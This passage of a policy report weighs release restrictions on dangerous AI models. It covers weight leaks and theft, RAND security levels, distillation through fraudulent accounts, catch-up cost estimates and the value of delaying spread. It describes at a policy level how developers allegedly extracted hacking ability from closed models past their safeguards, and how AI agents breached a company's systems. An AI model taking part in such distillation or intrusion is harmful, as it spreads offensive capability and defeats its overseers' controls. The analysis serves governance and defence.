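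The coalition's purpose is a bigger obstacle, because Washington wants to keep sensitive technology away from China and a shared release restriction would need China as a partner. The Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, in *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026), repeats the foreign ministry's objection to exclusive groups. It also cites a September report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, which found that many middle powers avoid choosing sides and join everything. Such countries might accept a release restriction if both Washington and Beijing asked for it, but they would have little reason to accept one from a coalition aimed at either.

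### Sovereignty and the World AI Cooperation Organization

Governments outside the two leading countries share companies' worries about losing access and sending data abroad, and they also want to inspect the systems they rely on. Cheung and Wang trace this argument to the legal scholars Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei, who were arguing for China, but it applies just as well to Brazil or France. A government that holds the weights can run the model offline and adapt it to classified material.

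China has set up an institution to meet this demand. In July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization, whose stated aim is to close the "intelligence gap" for developing countries. Cheung and Wang compare it with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China established about a decade earlier, though the new organisation mainly provides access to models instead of loans. China can deliver this help quickly because many of the models are already online.

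If China agreed to withhold its most dangerous models, it would have less to offer these countries. It could still give them older or safer ones, which would be enough for most schools, hospitals and farms. But members might still resent the deal, especially since Beijing and Washington would both keep the withheld models for themselves.

Free Chinese models don't make a country fully independent either. Zhang argues that countries that adopt them will naturally accept the technical standards and rules that come with them. Those countries also depend on China to publish the next version. A government that wants to avoid both kinds of dependence has to pay to train its own models, as European investors and customers are doing with Mistral.

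Belfield's proposed agency would promote access to AI and share its benefits as well as enforce safeguards. The agency could guarantee compliant states access to withheld models through an online service, which would keep the weights in one place but leave those states at risk of being cut off again. It could instead let them hold copies in secure national data centres. That would come much closer to meeting their demand for sovereignty, but each extra copy would increase the risk of theft.

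## How far would leaks, theft and distillation undo a restriction?

A release restriction controls what a developer does with its weights, but a capability can also spread without the developer's consent. A trusted recipient may leak the weights, a spy or an employee may steal them, or a competitor may train an imitation on answers from the model's online service. A restriction can survive several thefts if every thief keeps the weights private, but it fails once anyone uploads them publicly.

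### Leaks by people with permission

In February 2023 Meta announced a family of language models called LLaMA and offered the weights only to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but hobbyists were soon running the smallest version on laptops, and the licence did little to restrict people who had never agreed to it.

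In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was a compressed copy of an older Mistral model, leaked by an employee of an early-access customer. The copy carried a watermark, which can help a developer trace a leak to the recipient responsible but can't retrieve the file. Mistral left the model online and only suggested that the uploader credit the company.

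Neither model was the strongest of its day, so neither leak gave the public a frontier capability. But both began when a developer gave weights to outsiders it trusted. Sharing weights with fewer people lowers the risk of a leak but does not remove it. If each recipient had a one in a thousand chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be 2 per cent with 20 recipients and 63 per cent with 1,000. This is a reason to be wary of tiered schemes that hand out weights, and of giving hosting companies a copy before launch. A regulator who wants outside experts to examine a model can have them work on computers that the developer or the state controls.

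### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a RAND report, examines how developers could prevent theft. It identifies 38 distinct ways to attack and estimates which kinds of attacker could manage each, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a co-author's security company. The report defines five security levels (SLs) by the strongest attacker a developer could probably keep out.

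| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Rough resources of such an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
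| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable state agencies | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Developers don't publicly state their security levels, according to *Security*, a talk from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI. The speaker adds that researchers sometimes still keep model weights on their own laptops, though this is becoming less common.

The leading companies are probably still short of SL5. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it aimed to stop most non-state attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or state programmes that specifically targeted the company. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which sets out requirements for data centres, is only a first revision. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach SL5. Nevo also expects AI to strengthen attackers with few resources, so a company that leaves its defences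 unchanged could drop to a lower security level.

The size of the weights file helps defenders somewhat. Kimi K3's weights would take about 35 hours to copy over a 100-megabit-per-second connection, so a company that limits outgoing data has a chance to notice the theft. But criminals do manage thefts on this scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters gang taking more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider.

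### The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

On 30 September 2026 a recording device turned up in an OpenAI conference room, plugged into the back of a television. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October, and prosecutors charged the engineer with trying to intercept conversations, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI fired the engineer and said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. The Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty.

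RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) deals with leaks of training methods, a separate problem from theft of model weights. Methods are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and a brief conversation can give some of them away. A microphone can record an explanation of how to train a better model, though not trillions of weights. A competitor who learns a method still has to pay for a training run, so this sort of leak shortens the delay created by a restriction but doesn't eliminate it.

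Later in October, the security start-up Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* that the agents got in through third-party software in less than 12 hours. They reached salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages, according to Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026). Anthropic said that the breach did not compromise its weights, source code or users' conversations with Claude. It added that its monitoring had caught part of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security.

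So the intrusion is not evidence that Cathedral could have reached the weights. But salary records and private messages could help a spy decide which employee to approach, and employees have access that outsiders lack. In 2024 a US grand jury indicted a Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working for two companies in China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*.

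### Keeping stolen weights or publishing them

A government that steals a model has good reasons to keep it secret, because publishing the weights would reveal the theft and give the model to all its rivals. The government could still use the model for hacking or to help its own developers catch up, so the victim would lose part of its lead. But a criminal in a third country would be no closer to having the model.

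The United States and China could spy on each other's developers without undoing a shared release restriction, as long as neither published what it stole. But a stolen copy could still leak from the thief's own computers, or from contractors the thief shared it with.

Criminals are less likely to keep weights private. The gang in Anthropic's account put its stolen data on a public website to press the victim to pay, and a gang with a model's weights could do the same. An employee who believed that everyone should have the model might also publish it. SL3 is the level meant to stop both kinds of attacker. A company at SL3 would still be exposed to the best intelligence agencies, but it would be protected against many of the thieves most likely to publish the weights.

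If a thief published a stolen model, governments could still order hosting companies to refuse it. MacCarthy argues that outlawing a dangerous model would push it onto the dark web, where ordinary companies and users would find it about as unattractive as stolen credit cards. Such a ban would make a model the size of K3 hard for most people to run, but would hinder a group with its own machines much less.

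### The distillation allegations of 2026

Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. American companies object when competitors distil those models without permission, through false accounts.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In June it accused Alibaba of collecting a further 28.8 million, according to Uren's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026). By September it was accusing seven Chinese developers and gave figures for five.

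| Developer | Exchanges Anthropic attributed to it | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

Anthropic alleges that the other two, SenseTime and MiniMax, obtained exchanges through resellers. MiniMax allegedly set up its own reseller behind a shell company.

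The totals probably overstate how much material went into training. Anthropic also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing some of their customers' questions to Claude and presenting the answers as their own models' work. Moonshot saved some of those exchanges for training, according to Anthropic, but may not have saved all of them.

On 8 September, three American security agencies made similar accusations against six Chinese companies. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. They were more cautious about Beijing's role, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness".

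None of the six companies answered requests for comment. A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The embassy had already dismissed an earlier White House accusation as "pure slander" (PC Gamer, *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns*). Tian Feng, formerly of SenseTime's research institute, told Chen and Zhang (2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*) that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic wanted to protect a monopoly. The first point is true but doesn't address the alleged false accounts. On the second, Anthropic does have an interest in how people explain Chinese progress, because it sells competing models and has long supported chip controls on China.

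### How much ability does distillation transfer?

The number of exchanges doesn't show how much a model learned from them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) similarly notes that the September disclosures don't measure how much China's AI sector relies on distillation.

Published experiments on distillation have had mixed results. In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley trained smaller models on ChatGPT's answers. The models copied ChatGPT's confident style well enough to impress human graders, but closed little of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the training examples didn't cover.

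DeepSeek had much better results in its January 2025 paper on R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The company trained a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on about 800,000 examples, mostly R1's worked reasoning. The smaller model scored 72.6 per cent on a hard mathematics competition, close to R1's 79.8 per cent, although R1 was about 20 times larger. When DeepSeek trained the same Qwen model by trial and error instead, it scored only 47 per cent.

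The two studies may differ largely because a student model learns more from a worked solution than from a bare answer. That would explain why the accused companies allegedly tried so hard to extract Claude's reasoning, which Anthropic hides or summarises. Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges are nearly 190 times as many as DeepSeek needed, though many may have been useless for training.

Anthropic reports from its own research that distillation can give "significant uplift" in coding, reasoning and agentic tasks, with fewer exchanges than the accused companies collected. It also reports that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the exchanges contain little about either subject. If so, a provider can't prevent dangerous copying just by blocking questions about weapons. But Anthropic gave no measurements with these findings, so outsiders can't tell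 how large the effect is.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is the closest to a complete example of copying undoing a restriction. Anthropic alleges that Z.ai's researchers used American models to improve GLM-5.3's hacking ability before its release. The model's hacking score then more than doubled, and Z.ai published the weights after its two-week delay. If the allegation is right, some of an ability that American companies had offered only through a paid service ended up in a public file. Nobody outside Z.ai knows how much of the improvement came from copying.

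Distillation still requires a capable base model, chips and skilled staff, so developers are more able to use it than ordinary criminals. The companies that Anthropic and the agencies accused are all in China, so China's half of a joint restriction would cover them. Alibaba might distil an American model above the danger threshold, but it couldn't lawfully publish the result. Distillation therefore threatens containment mainly when the company is in a state outside the agreement, or when a member state fails to enforce its rule.

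### Adding security duties and limits on access

A state that restricts release could also require SL3 security for any model above the danger threshold, then SL4 by a fixed date, and apply the same standard to cloud companies and testers that hold copies. China would have more catching up to do than the United States, because a developer that plans to publish its weights within days has little reason to spend heavily on guarding them. Under a restriction, it might have to guard them for years.

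China could also punish leaks and theft as national-security offences, an idea its officials raised with developers, according to Cheung and Wang. The threat of prosecution could deter employees and push companies to spend more on security, but it would do little to deter foreign spies who never enter China. It could also lead managers to hide an accidental leak, which would make matters worse because hosting sites have the best chance of slowing a leaked file's spread in the first hours. Officials would also need to define a leak in a way that excludes ordinary open releases.

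Some evidence suggests that limits on service access hinder distillation. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it offers only to selected organisations. It also reports that Z.ai gave up copying the hacking ability of Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. But Z.ai then allegedly turned to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because it judged their safeguards weaker. A common minimum standard would therefore give more protection than one company's precautions can.

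Restricting a service that anybody can buy is much harder. Uren describes a grey market that sells Chinese customers access to American models at 70 to 90 per cent below the official price. Some resellers also sell developers records of customers' exchanges with the models. When a provider demands identity checks, agents may travel to poor countries and recruit real people to pass them. Uren thinks June's export order on Fable and Mythos probably would have stopped Chinese distillation, but only because it stopped everyone from using the models.

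The American security agencies suggested that providers quietly alter their answers to suspected distillers. The Next Web objects that customers wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers without knowing it. Washington could also punish the companies that distill models, and Just Security carried a proposal to sanction them and add them to an export blacklist. But according to Uren, the administration had already shelved a plan to blacklist more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, because it wanted to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. Such penalties would be even harder to impose while the administration was asking China to withhold its own models.

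Even with all these duties in force, the best intelligence agencies could probably steal a model they badly wanted, but they would likely keep it to themselves. A determined insider might get past SL3 and publish the model. As long as companies sell access to strong models, a developer in a non-member state could train on those models' answers and legally publish the imitation. Keeping the most dangerous abilities out of the general service would limit what that developer could copy, but would also deny those abilities to most legitimate customers.

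## How long before others can train an equivalent model?

Even if nobody leaks, steals or copies a withheld model, other developers will eventually train an equally capable one, because the cost of reaching any given level of ability keeps falling. How long that takes depends mostly on how fast training gets cheaper and how much the next developer can spend.

### Why the cost falls

Training a program to label the photographs in a standard test with 93 per cent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) give this example in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They attribute such drops mainly to chipmakers selling more computation per dollar each year and researchers finding ways to get the same result with less of it.

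The cost of training an equivalent model falls mainly because of better methods, and less because of cheaper hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that the computing power a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.3 each year. At that rate, cheaper hardware alone would take nearly nine years to cut the cost by 90 per cent. The better methods include new model designs, a better balance between the number of weights and the amount of training text, and cleaner data.

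When a developer publishes a method, others can use it without repeating the failed experiments behind it. Leading American companies now publish much less than they did. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Unpublished methods still spread through leaks, independent discovery and employees who change jobs. Some Chinese developers still explain their methods in detail, as DeepSeek did with R1, and a rule that covers only weights would let them keep doing so.

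### A formula for the wait

Suppose a model costs *C* to train today and the cost of matching it falls by a factor of *r* each year. After *t* years the cost is *C*/*r*^*t*. An outsider with a budget of *B* can afford the training run once that cost has fallen to *B*, which happens after

*t* = ln(*C*/*B*) / ln(*r*)

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. If the model costs $1 billion and the outsider has $10 million, the wait is 4.2 years at *r* = 3 and 2 years at *r* = 10. These figures are only illustrative.

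For a long time the standard estimate of progress in methods came from a 2024 study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. It covered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed for a given result halved every 8.4 months, or fell by a factor of 2.7 a year. Several later publications still rely on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites it for an estimate that efficiency improves by a factor of two to six a year.

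Two newer estimates are somewhat higher. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a figure of 3.2 times a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 6.8. It comes from the falling price of running open-weight models that reach a fixed score on a science test, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Although this is the price of running models rather than training them, the paper finds that the two rates are close. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale, so that they could compare models with no tests in common. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives their estimate as about six times a year.

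Multiplying these estimates by 1.3 to account for hardware gives *r*. The central estimate of 3.2 gives an *r* of 4.2, the bottom of its range gives 2, and the estimate of 6 gives 7.8. The best recent figure for *C* is the Safety Report's "hundreds of millions" of dollars for a leading model. The table uses $500 million.

| Outsider's budget | Wait at *r* = 2 | Wait at *r* = 4.2 | Wait at *r* = 7.8 |
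|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 3.3 years | 1.6 years | 1.1 years |
| $5 million | 6.6 years | 3.2 years | 2.2 years |
| $500,000 | 10 years | 4.8 years | 3.4 years |

A mistake about the training cost changes the waits less than a mistake about *r*. If the model cost $1 billion, each wait in the middle column would be only about six months longer. But *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites published estimates of progress in methods that range from 3 to 60 times a year. At 60 times a year, the developer with $5 million would wait about 13 months.

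The formula also treats the outsider's budget as fixed. At *r* = 4.2, a start-up that begins with $50 million and doubles its spending every year would wait 13 months instead of 19. But the wait could be longer than the formula gives, because *C* covers only the final training run, not salaries, data or failed experiments, and the training itself takes months.

### Does an outsider get the full saving?

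An outsider may not benefit from every improvement that goes into *r*. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that developers keep a meaningful part of their efficiency gains to themselves, so technology may spread more slowly than people often assume. It also finds that most progress at the frontier comes from more compute, while better methods matter most for cheaper models below it. An outsider trying to match last year's best model works below the frontier, where published methods help most.

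Some methods also save much more in a large training run than in a small one. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), two such changes could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. One was the switch from an older type of network to the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. The other was a better balance between a model's size and its training data. If this is right, estimates that mostly reflect large training runs overstate the savings for a developer with $500,000. A company like Mistral, with thousands of chips, would benefit more.

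The measured rate also depended on a rapidly growing workforce. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites data showing that AI laboratories' staff has grown by roughly 140 per cent a year since ChatGPT's release. If hiring slowed, new methods might arrive more slowly.

Outsiders also need chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. That leaves roughly 18 per cent for all other countries combined, and American companies own some of the data centres there. But each year the world adds about two and a half times as much capacity as it did the year before, so outsiders would get many more chips even if their share stayed constant.

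### The leaders move ahead too

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of training becoming cheaper over time. Under the access effect, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. Under the performance effect, a given amount of money buys better performance, so a developer that already spends heavily moves further ahead.

Their model has two steps. Hardware converts an investment *i* into a number of operations, *f*_h(*i*), and algorithms convert those operations into performance, *f*_a(*f*_h(*i*)). When either function improves, the curve relating investment to performance shifts, so a developer can pay less for the same performance or get better performance for the same price.

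They illustrate this with three developers: a large company that spends heavily, a medium-sized firm and an individual. The large company reaches some new "Capability X" first, followed by the firm and eventually the individual. By then the large company has gone well beyond X. In practice its lead may be larger still, because it increases its budget every year and keeps some discoveries secret.

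*From AGI to ASI* estimates that better hardware, higher spending and better methods together multiply the effective computation behind leading models by about ten each year. Suppose a developer with $5 million needs 3.2 years to match a model withheld today. If the trend continued, leading developers would by then be using about 1,600 times as much effective computation as they do today.

This supports the argument for a small agreement, at least for a while. Dangerous abilities will usually appear first at the few companies that spend the most, so the governments with authority over those companies can address those abilities first. Pilz and colleagues likewise conclude that overseeing large investors can address the most severe risks "at least for a time". But a wider lead for those companies doesn't make an old model less dangerous. A model that can help someone make a pathogen can still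 do so when it's three years behind the frontier and a small firm can afford to train it.

The lead may shrink on tasks where extra performance stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits had passed 99 per cent accuracy by the early 2000s, so later spending improved them very little and other developers could catch up. If a dangerous task has a similar ceiling, latecomers will eventually perform it as well as the leaders.

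### How far behind are downloadable models?

The measured open-weight lag, the time between an ability's appearance in a closed model and in a downloadable one, is much shorter than the periods in the table. Raschka counts from the first day a publicly available closed model matched or beat an open-weight model's score on an index of general ability to the day the open-weight model's weights became public. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, on 4 November. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier. No open-weight model had overtaken Kimi by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days, or about three months. By then, Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368.

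The lag at release was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo. Raschka warns that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The time from a model's creation to the release of an open equivalent is therefore probably longer than these lags.

Other overall estimates are close. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for the best open-weight models since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete.

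Open-weight models are further behind in cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses an Epoch AI index that combines several security tests into one score. In October 2026 the best open-weight model on the index was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, with 160. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report 157 for GPT-5.4, released in March, and 162 for GPT-5.5, released in April. That puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. But its weights had been public since late August, so the lag at release was nearer five months. Mantell and Stewart caution that some models' scores come from only a few tests.

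Britain's state testing body, AISI, found a similar lag with its own tests. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind closed models, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. The choice of test matters. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that open-weight models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

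### Why these lags don't measure independent training

Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Meta and Amazon would all have to obey a joint Chinese and American restriction, so the lags above show how soon such companies publish models when their governments allow it, not how soon anyone else could train one. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a guest lecture at Harvard, lists the most important open-weight models since 2023. Two of the four entries for 2023 are Mistral's, and every later entry comes from an American or Chinese developer.

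A restriction depends on the independent-training lag, which is the time until a developer outside the restricting states could train an equal model without using those states' published or stolen weights. This lag is probably longer today than the open-weight lag, because the best outside developer is behind the best Chinese ones. It is hard to measure because outside developers have so far had access to many published Chinese and American models.

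Money may be a bigger barrier than knowledge. Ho and colleagues found in late 2025 that the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other on their scale, while the frontier was advancing by 0.55 units a year, so the tenth-best model was only four or five months behind the best. The leading group included models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. Well-funded American competitors evidently matched each other's results quickly, even though they kept their weights private.

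Mistral provides the best clue about how quickly outsiders could catch up. It published Large 4 in October, 94 days after Moonshot published Kimi K3, and Large 4 scored ten points higher than K3 on a combined test of cybersecurity skills. If K3 was as far behind the closed frontier in cybersecurity as AISI found GLM-5.2 to be, Mistral would have reached K3's level roughly seven to ten months after a closed model did. This estimate is crude because it combines different tests and because K3 was better at cyberattacks than GLM-5.2. It also concerns a level of ability well below that of the strongest closed models.

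The estimated wait is longer when based on Mistral's hardware. At the speed assumed earlier, its cluster of 3,800 chips would perform about 3 × 10^25 operations in a 90-day training run. If a withheld model took ten times as many operations and Mistral bought no more chips, it could match the model only through better methods. That would take 2.1 years if training became three times as efficient each year, or 1.3 years if it became six times as efficient. For a well-funded outsider, then, the lag could plausibly range from under a year to about two years. A developer with a few million dollars would probably need longer.

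Governments can pay for training too. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code. The project shows that a country without a large AI company can train a model from scratch, but not that it can get close to the frontier.

### Building on weights already published

A restriction that began tomorrow would leave Kimi K3.1 Pro and thousands of other models online. Outsiders could build on these models, as the developers of K2 Think did with an earlier one, so they might match a withheld model sooner than the lag for independently trained models suggests.

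The value of this head start would shrink over time. If effective computation grows tenfold a year, a public model three months behind the frontier was trained with about 56 per cent as much as the best closed model. In the most favourable case, an outsider would have to supply only the remaining 44 per cent, which at *r* = 4.2 would shorten the wait by about seven months. But if the withheld model used ten times as much effective computation as the best public one, the head start would save at most a tenth of the computation and about a month.

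This arithmetic works better for general ability than for particular skills, which a developer can sometimes improve quickly. Z.ai more than doubled its hacking score between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and Lambert's list dates those models to June and August. An outsider with the public GLM-5.3 weights and good training examples, perhaps distilled from a closed service, might make a similar improvement without paying to train a new model. A restriction is therefore likely to stay effective longer for abilities that depend on the scale of training than for those that further training can add to an existing model.

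### Could AI-assisted research shorten the wait?

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that better training methods come mostly from intellectual work, which AI may be able to automate relatively early. If methods improved twice as fast as the central estimate, they would cut the computation needed about tenfold a year instead of threefold. The wait for a developer with $5 million would then fall from 3.2 years to 1.8.

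Whether outsiders got that benefit would depend on who had the best AI researchers and what they did with the results. The leading companies would probably use their own models first and keep many of the discoveries secret. Their lead would then grow, while an outsider's costs might fall no faster than before. If the discoveries leaked or were published, everyone's costs would fall.

An outsider could rent a closed model to help with research, if its developer allowed it. Open-weight models, which outsiders can download, are less useful for now. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks drawn from its own work, including coding, data analysis and research design. Mantell and Stewart report that the closed models did best on well-defined tasks, while the open-weight models struggled even on those. If a restriction stopped developers from publishing newer models, outsiders who relied on downloads would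 also fall further behind in research assistance.

There are early signs that AI is speeding up progress at the frontier. Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's general index in November 2026, more than the recent trend predicted, but they caution that this is only one data point. Even with much faster research, outsiders would need chips to test new ideas and train a model.

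### When a compute threshold goes out of date

The withdrawn American diffusion rule and China's draft export catalogue both set a threshold of 10^26 operations. As methods improve, developers can reach the same ability with fewer operations, so the threshold no longer covers every model with that ability. Cheaper hardware doesn't directly change which models are covered, because the threshold is set in operations rather than dollars.

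Suppose a model needed exactly 10^26 operations in 2026. The table shows how many operations a developer would need to match it later.

| Year | If methods improve 3 times a year | If methods improve 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 2027 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2028 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 2029 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

By 2028, a cluster the size of Mistral's could train an equivalent model in about a month at the slower rate, or in eight or nine days at the faster one. To keep covering models as capable as the original, regulators would have to cut the threshold by at least two-thirds every year.

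A fixed threshold also covers more and more models that pose little danger by the standards of the time. The Safety Report says the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year and has probably exceeded 10^26 operations. Ordinary commercial models may pass that level within a few years.

Some models can be dangerous even if they take little computation to train. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 operations to train, and that similar tools could help in developing biological weapons. General models can also perform better when they run longer on each answer, which doesn't increase the number of training operations.

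Regulators can update thresholds or add other criteria. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can change that figure as methods and hardware improve, and can also designate a model trained with less computation because of what it can do. For a release restriction, it would be better still to test directly for dangerous abilities and use computation mainly to decide which developers' models must be tested.

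But lowering the threshold only helps if the developers it newly covers are in participating countries. *The Closing Window* warns that training will eventually move to small clusters nobody monitors, and that if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, governing AI by regulating computing power would probably become infeasible. Long before one chip is enough, companies and universities in many more countries would be able to train a model that only American and Chinese developers can train today. Those countries' governments would then have to join the restriction too.

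## What would the delay be worth, and what would it cost?

Restricting release in a few states can delay outsiders' access to a dangerous ability, perhaps by several months to two years if they are well funded. It can't prevent access permanently, because somebody elsewhere will eventually train a model that has the ability. The value of the delay depends on how much harm defenders can prevent by preparing, and on whether they do so.

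### Toner's adaptation buffer

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling who has a technology gets harder as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks good uses along with bad ones. It urges governments to also work on adaptation, meaning steps that reduce the harm an AI capability does once it has spread.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, applies a similar idea to hackers and terrorists. She accepts that advanced AI could make it much easier to attack a power grid or release a new pathogen, that some people would try, and that existing defences might fail. But she doesn't think this means governments must keep such models out of reach indefinitely by tracking chips, locking down weights and building in safeguards.

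Toner's reason is that training keeps getting cheaper, so officials who want to contain a given ability, such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox, must watch more people every year. Toner compares this to a world where the uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up investigating anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

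Toner calls the time between an ability first appearing at the frontier and becoming widely available an "adaptation buffer". During this time, defenders know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do. Governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying release or by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier, and Toner favours both. Toner's argument is therefore compatible with a release restriction of a year or two, provided defenders use the time.

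Suppose the necessary defences take *T* months to build and a restriction delays the ability's spread by *D* months. If defenders start when the closed model appears, society is exposed for *T* − *D* months, or not at all if *D* is longer than *T*. If they start only when attackers get the model, the delay postpones the harm, but the exposure still lasts *T* months. With *T* at 18 months, a five-month delay leaves 13 months of exposure if defenders start at once and 18 if they wait.

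### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic put this idea into practice in April 2026 without a government order. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview but offered the model only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing (Anthropic, 2026). The founding partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. They were to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports that the project had about 50 partners by May and later added about 150 more. In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with another programme for security professionals and created three tiers of access (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*).

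Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence on how unusual Mythos Preview was. On an index built from about fifteen tests, the model was roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of the tests measure how well a model exploits known flaws.

Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws is less clear. In April, 21 organisations recorded 142 per cent more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline, and in May they recorded 262 per cent more. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free usage, so the organisations may have found more simply because they searched more. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

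If this assessment is right, Mythos was a favourable case for restriction. Attackers have to exploit flaws, while defenders mainly have to find and repair them, and defenders outside Glasswing could already find many flaws with ordinary models. They did lose some help in ruling out false alarms, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real.

The head start was short. In April, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, expected open-weight models to catch up at finding bugs in about six months, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 on 28 August, less than five months after the Mythos announcement. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic analysis (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos, was strong at building complete attacks without human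 help. Because Z.ai was free to publish, Anthropic's restraint could not make the head start longer, but a Chinese release restriction could have.

### How many flaws did defenders fix?

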